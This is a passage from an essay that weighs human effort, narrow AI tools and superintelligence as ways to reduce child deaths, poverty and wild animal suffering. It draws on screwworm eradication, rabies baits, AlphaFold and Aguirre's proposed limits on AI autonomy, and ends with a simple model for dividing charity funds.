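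Then rich countries cut their aid. Health aid fell by just under 27 per cent in 2025, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Reuters' *UN: About 4.9 Million Children Under 5 Died in 2024* (2026). The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that child deaths would rise that year for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. (The UN's 4.9 million for 2024 comes from a different set of estimates, so the two figures don't show a fall.) The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, mainly blames the withdrawal of aid. But the rise is a modelled estimate, and Suzman told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’*, that it wasn't yet clear whether 2025 was an anomaly or the start of a long reversal.

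Progress against poverty has nearly stopped. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* projects that about 9 per cent of people will be extremely poor in 2030, compared with 10 per cent now. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) finds that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Mahler warns that 600 million more people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if those countries stay on their present path. A broader UN index, which also counts things such as schooling and sanitation, rose in 2026 for the first time since its creation in 2010. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) attributes much of the rise to population growth and reports that only 13 of the 108 countries had new data.

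UNICEF projects that 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030 on current trends. If every country had the average death rates of rich countries, the figure would be 9.9 million. So existing medicine, with the money and institutions to deliver it, could prevent nearly two thirds of these deaths. New science matters most for the remaining third, though it could also make some of the other deaths much cheaper to prevent. For example, a premature baby in Chad needs a hospital with trained nurses and reliable electricity, and a cheap drug that prevented premature birth would make much of that care unnecessary.

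A supporter of the indirect route can fairly object that people have known for decades how to prevent most of these deaths and have let them happen anyway. This is a serious objection to relying on human effort instead. It is also a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would help as much as its abilities allow, if the same governments decide how to use it.

### How people drove out the screwworm

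The most ambitious campaign against a parasite of wild animals was meant to protect cattle. It targeted the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The National Agricultural Library's *The New World Screwworm* describes how American government scientists learned to eradicate it. The entomologist Edward Knipling realised that a female that mates with a sterile male will never have offspring, because females mate only once. His colleague Raymond Bushland learned to rear the flies on ground meat and blood and sterilise them with radiation.

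The method becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks. Suppose an island has a million wild males, and each generation is normally the same size as the last. If people release 9 million sterile males, only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 100,000 wild males. With another 9 million sterile males, about one mating in 91 is fertile, which leaves about 1,100 wild males. After a third release, probably none are left. A generation takes about three weeks, so the whole process would take about nine weeks. When scientists tried the method on the island of Curaçao in 1954, it took ten.

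Eradicating the fly from a continent took much longer, because flies kept arriving from the south. The United States declared itself free of the fly in 1966, but had a severe outbreak in 1972. It then worked with Mexico and the countries of Central America to push the flies back to Panama, where the continent is narrow. From 2006, a plant there bred sterile flies to maintain a permanent barrier.

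The barrier failed in 2023. Detections in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2025), and the parasite spread north. It reached a calf in Texas in June 2026. By 29 November, the United States had confirmed 191 infested animals, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The UN's food agency blames the spread on illegal livestock trading and gaps in surveillance, among other things.

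People still know how to stop the flies, but they can't currently make enough sterile ones. Two plants together produce about 200 million a week, according to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). In the 1980s, a single plant in Mexico produced 500 million. The United States is building another plant for about $600 million and expects to open it in April 2027. The method still eliminates small outbreaks quickly, as it did in the Florida Keys in 2017, according to *New World Screwworm* from APHIS, the agency that runs the American campaign.

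The campaign presumably spared a vast number of deer and other wild animals a horrible death, but nobody counted them. Even now, nearly all the confirmed cases are in livestock and pets, and KEDT mentions only two in wild elk. Ranchers inspect their cattle for wounds, while most infested deer die unnoticed.

### Vaccines and contraceptives for wild animals

People have also vaccinated wild animals. In 1978, Swiss researchers began putting out chicken heads containing a rabies vaccine for foxes to eat. Over the next three decades, 24 European countries ran similar programmes, mostly dropping manufactured baits from aircraft, and eliminated fox rabies from most of western and central Europe. In the United States and Canada, similar baits have protected raccoons, coyotes and foxes.

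Vaccination has eradicated one disease of wild animals, rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, buffalo and wildebeest. Vets eliminated it by vaccinating cattle, and the world was declared free of it in 2011. The result in the Serengeti was much like the example of the island of deer. After vaccination of nearby cattle removed the disease from the wildebeest in the 1960s, their numbers rose from about 250,000 to more than a million, until food limited them and hunger became their main cause of death. Many more wildebeest lived, free of the disease, but whether they were better off overall depends on how good an ordinary wildebeest's life is.

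Contraceptives could prevent that kind of growth, but people have used them only on a small scale. On Assateague Island, off Maryland, rangers have darted wild mares with a contraceptive since the 1990s. The herd shrank from about 175 horses to about 80 without anyone killing or removing large numbers of them. Treated mares also lived much longer, probably because pregnancy and nursing are exhausting. Wild Animal Initiative counts fertility control among the few areas where research is close to useful results.

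| Effort | What it has achieved | Compared with all suffering in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile screwworm flies | Protected warm-blooded animals across much of a continent for decades | One parasite, with no effect on hunger, cold or predation |
| Rabies vaccine in baits | Eliminated fox rabies from much of Europe | If it protects 10 million animals at a time, about one wild land mammal in 14,000 |
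| Fertility control | Limited single herds, such as the 80 horses on Assateague | Almost nothing so far |

None of these efforts helps fish or insects, which make up nearly all wild animals. But people have hardly tried to help wild animals. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* gives the research group's 2024 revenue as $3.8 million, an amount that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now invest in under three minutes. The case for building superintelligence to help wild animals would be much stronger if this were the best that people could do with a serious effort.

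### What AlphaFold shows about narrow AI

Narrow AI falls between human effort with ordinary tools and superintelligence, and DeepMind's AlphaFold is the usual example. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. By one rough count, an average protein could fold in 10^300 ways, so no computer could try them all. Structural biologists had spent decades working out the known shapes with expensive equipment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on those shapes so that it could predict a new one in seconds, and published its predictions in a free database.

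Researchers have used the predictions widely. A team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of a malaria protein they wanted to target with a vaccine. Isomorphic Labs, a company Hassabis also runs, uses later versions to design drugs. But no approved medicine is yet known to have begun with an AlphaFold prediction. DeepMind published the full database only in 2022, and a new drug often takes about ten years to develop. The effect on patients so far is small, and it's too early to know how large it will become.

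Both sides cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Supporters of superintelligence say it shows that a lack of intelligence was the bottleneck, since biologists had worked on the problem for 50 years. They expect that an AI able to do the same for every problem in biology would transform medicine. Critics answer that AlphaFold can do only this one task. They argue that people got the benefit without risking a catastrophe, because AlphaFold has no plans of its own and can't break out of a laboratory's computers.

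In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says he looks for problems to solve with AI that have an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data (or a simulator to produce it), and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all of these, though the 150,000 known shapes were "just about enough data". Wild animal welfare has neither the data nor an agreed measure of success. A narrow AI can't learn to predict which meadows are best for voles if nobody has measured any voles' welfare. Poverty has plenty of data, but a poor country can't rerun its economy to test different policies, and its leaders may not agree on what they want.

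These limits come from both the problems and the AI. A superintelligence would also lack measurements of happy voles, but it could design experiments to get them, whereas a narrow AI depends on people to design them.

### Aguirre's case for tools

The fullest case for the middle option is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. He separates three properties of AI, which are autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but has no autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks people can control systems that have one or two of these properties to a high degree, and that such tools can provide most of what people want from AI, including medical research. He sees the danger in combining all three,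 because such a system could replace people instead of helping them, and could act against them.

He therefore wants governments to prevent that combination. They would cap the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and also limit the speed at which the model may run. Companies that built highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. The liability would give companies a financial reason to build tools instead.

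One objection is that some problems need general ability. Ending factory farming, for instance, involves cell biology, factory design, law and shoppers' tastes, and someone has to see how they fit together. Aguirre answers that people can do that part, with a tool for each of the others. In Jones's model of research, keeping people in charge of a tenth of the work could give up a great deal of speed but would still allow the tenfold acceleration Amodei hopes for. Hassabis expects AI to be a tool for about the next decade, with people supplying the hypotheses and becoming perhaps 10 or 100 times as efficient.

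The other objection is that AI built as a tool may not remain one. A company whose AI needs a person's approval at each step will be slower than a rival whose AI works alone, so customers will pay for autonomy. This has already happened in programming, where the newest tools that Demirer and colleagues studied carry out whole tasks alone. Keeping AI as a tool would now mean taking away something that people already pay for.

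Aguirre would reply that this is why he wants laws instead of relying on companies' restraint. But his limit on computing power would have to come down over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. It would also have to apply in every country that could build a large data centre. Narrow tools can be dangerous too, since a system that designs proteins for medicine might also help someone design a toxin.

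### Comparing the three paths

| | People with ordinary tools | People with narrow AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often decades | Faster research, but trials and delivery still take time | Perhaps decades of research in a few years, once it exists |
| Reach | Good where a method exists and someone pays for it, very limited for wild animals | Best for problems with plenty of data and a clear goal | Potentially almost everything, if it is willing to help |
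| Reversibility | Usually high, though an extinct species is gone | High for the tools, lower for some of their products, such as gene drives | Possibly none, especially after value lock-in |
| If it fails | People and animals go on suffering, but others can try again | The same, plus possible misuse | Possibly extinction or lasting misery |

A country can spend the next 20 years on vaccines and narrow AI and still build a superintelligence afterwards, with better safety research and perhaps fewer sick people who need it urgently. If it builds a bad superintelligence first, it may never get to try anything else. This is a strong reason to start with the slower paths, but it doesn't weaken the objection of the people who would die during those 20 years.

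Developing narrow AI first and delaying superintelligence would also be hard, because better chips and algorithms for narrow AI can help companies build superintelligence. A government that tried to do this would have to decide case by case which systems still counted as narrow tools.

The paths with and without superintelligence differ least where people already know what to do. A superintelligence would add little to the method for stopping screwworms, although it could run the campaign better and build the sterile-fly plants faster. The paths differ most for problems such as insect suffering, where people don't know whether there is a problem, and a mistake by a superintelligence could also do the most harm there.

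### Which work to leave for later AI

People who want to help wild animals today don't know when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. Wild Animal Initiative's report on transformative AI advises researchers to do more experiments and leave some modelling to AI if they expect transformative AI soon. If there were no chance of transformative AI, the report says, the priority would very likely be modelling.

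The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more is lost by leaving a question to it. A researcher loses little by waiting a year, but over a century scientists could help a great many animals. The report uses 20 years as a rough dividing line because the author expects the field to need about that long before it regularly influences decisions. People who expect AI later than that should mostly build up the field. People who expect it sooner, but are unsure what the world will look like afterwards, should divide their effort among helping animals directly, building the field and preparing to use AI.

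Questions that block all other work, such as how to measure welfare, are an exception. The report recommends continuing to work on the easiest of these now, even if an AI could later answer them faster.

It also recommends making wild animal welfare a respectable subject. Few officials have heard of it, and many conservationists and animal rights advocates think people should generally leave wild animals alone. That disagreement matters little while there are hardly any interventions to argue about. If AI suddenly made hundreds possible, people who had never considered the question would have to decide quickly which to allow.

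Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, tentatively concluded after only about two days of work that the animal welfare movement shouldn't change radically yet. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, thinks that carrying on as usual is clearly wrong for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. Alternatives include choosing projects that produce results quickly, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt less painful slaughter, or saving money and training staff for when transformative AI arrives. Harris is least optimistic about the quick projects, because ending factory farming before AI transforms the world might have much larger long-run effects.

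In *The future will be weirder than that*, Dickens argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence changes the world beyond recognition, and he rejects planning for anything in between. If he is right, a campaign to prepare shoppers for cultivated meat designed by AI makes sense in neither future, and the case for collecting field data is weaker, since a superintelligence powerful enough to transform the world would soon collect its own.

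### How to divide the money

The best way to split money between helping animals now and preparing for superintelligence depends on how likely superintelligence is and when it would arrive. Suppose a charity has $10 million and plans for the next 40 years. It can vaccinate wild animals now, or it can pay for data and public outreach that would later allow a superintelligence to help animals it would otherwise neglect. With either option, spending four times as much helps only twice as many animals, because the charity starts with the easiest ones to help. For the same money, preparation helps three times as many animals a year as vaccination, but only after a helpful superintelligence arrives. Vaccination then stops mattering, because the superintelligence would prevent the disease anyway.

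Let p be the chance that a helpful superintelligence arrives, and T the number of years until it does. On average, vaccination matters for V = 40 − p(40 − T) years. The preparation is worth P = 3p(40 − T) on the same scale. The best share of the money to spend on vaccination is

**V² / (V² + P²)**

If there is a 50 per cent chance that a helpful superintelligence arrives in 20 years, vaccination matters for 20 years or for 40, so V is 30. P is 3 × 0.5 × 20, which is also 30, so the charity should split its money evenly. Other assumptions give very different answers:

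| Chance of a helpful superintelligence | Best share for vaccination if it would arrive in 5 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 1% | 14% | 57% |

The best split depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to help, as well as how likely it is to arrive. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in 20 years, but only a 30 per cent chance that it then helps wild animals, and that otherwise the vaccination carries on as before. The chance of a helpful superintelligence is then 15 per cent, and the best share for vaccination rises from 50 to 94 per cent. People who are confident that superintelligence is coming can therefore still have good reason to spend nearly everything on direct work. Preparation should get a larger share if it could also make the superintelligence more likely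 to care about animals.

The case for acting now is stronger for human problems, because a child whom a charity saves from malaria goes on living after a superintelligence arrives. If the benefit lasts for the full 40 years and everything else stays the same, the even split in the middle of the table becomes 64 per cent for direct work.
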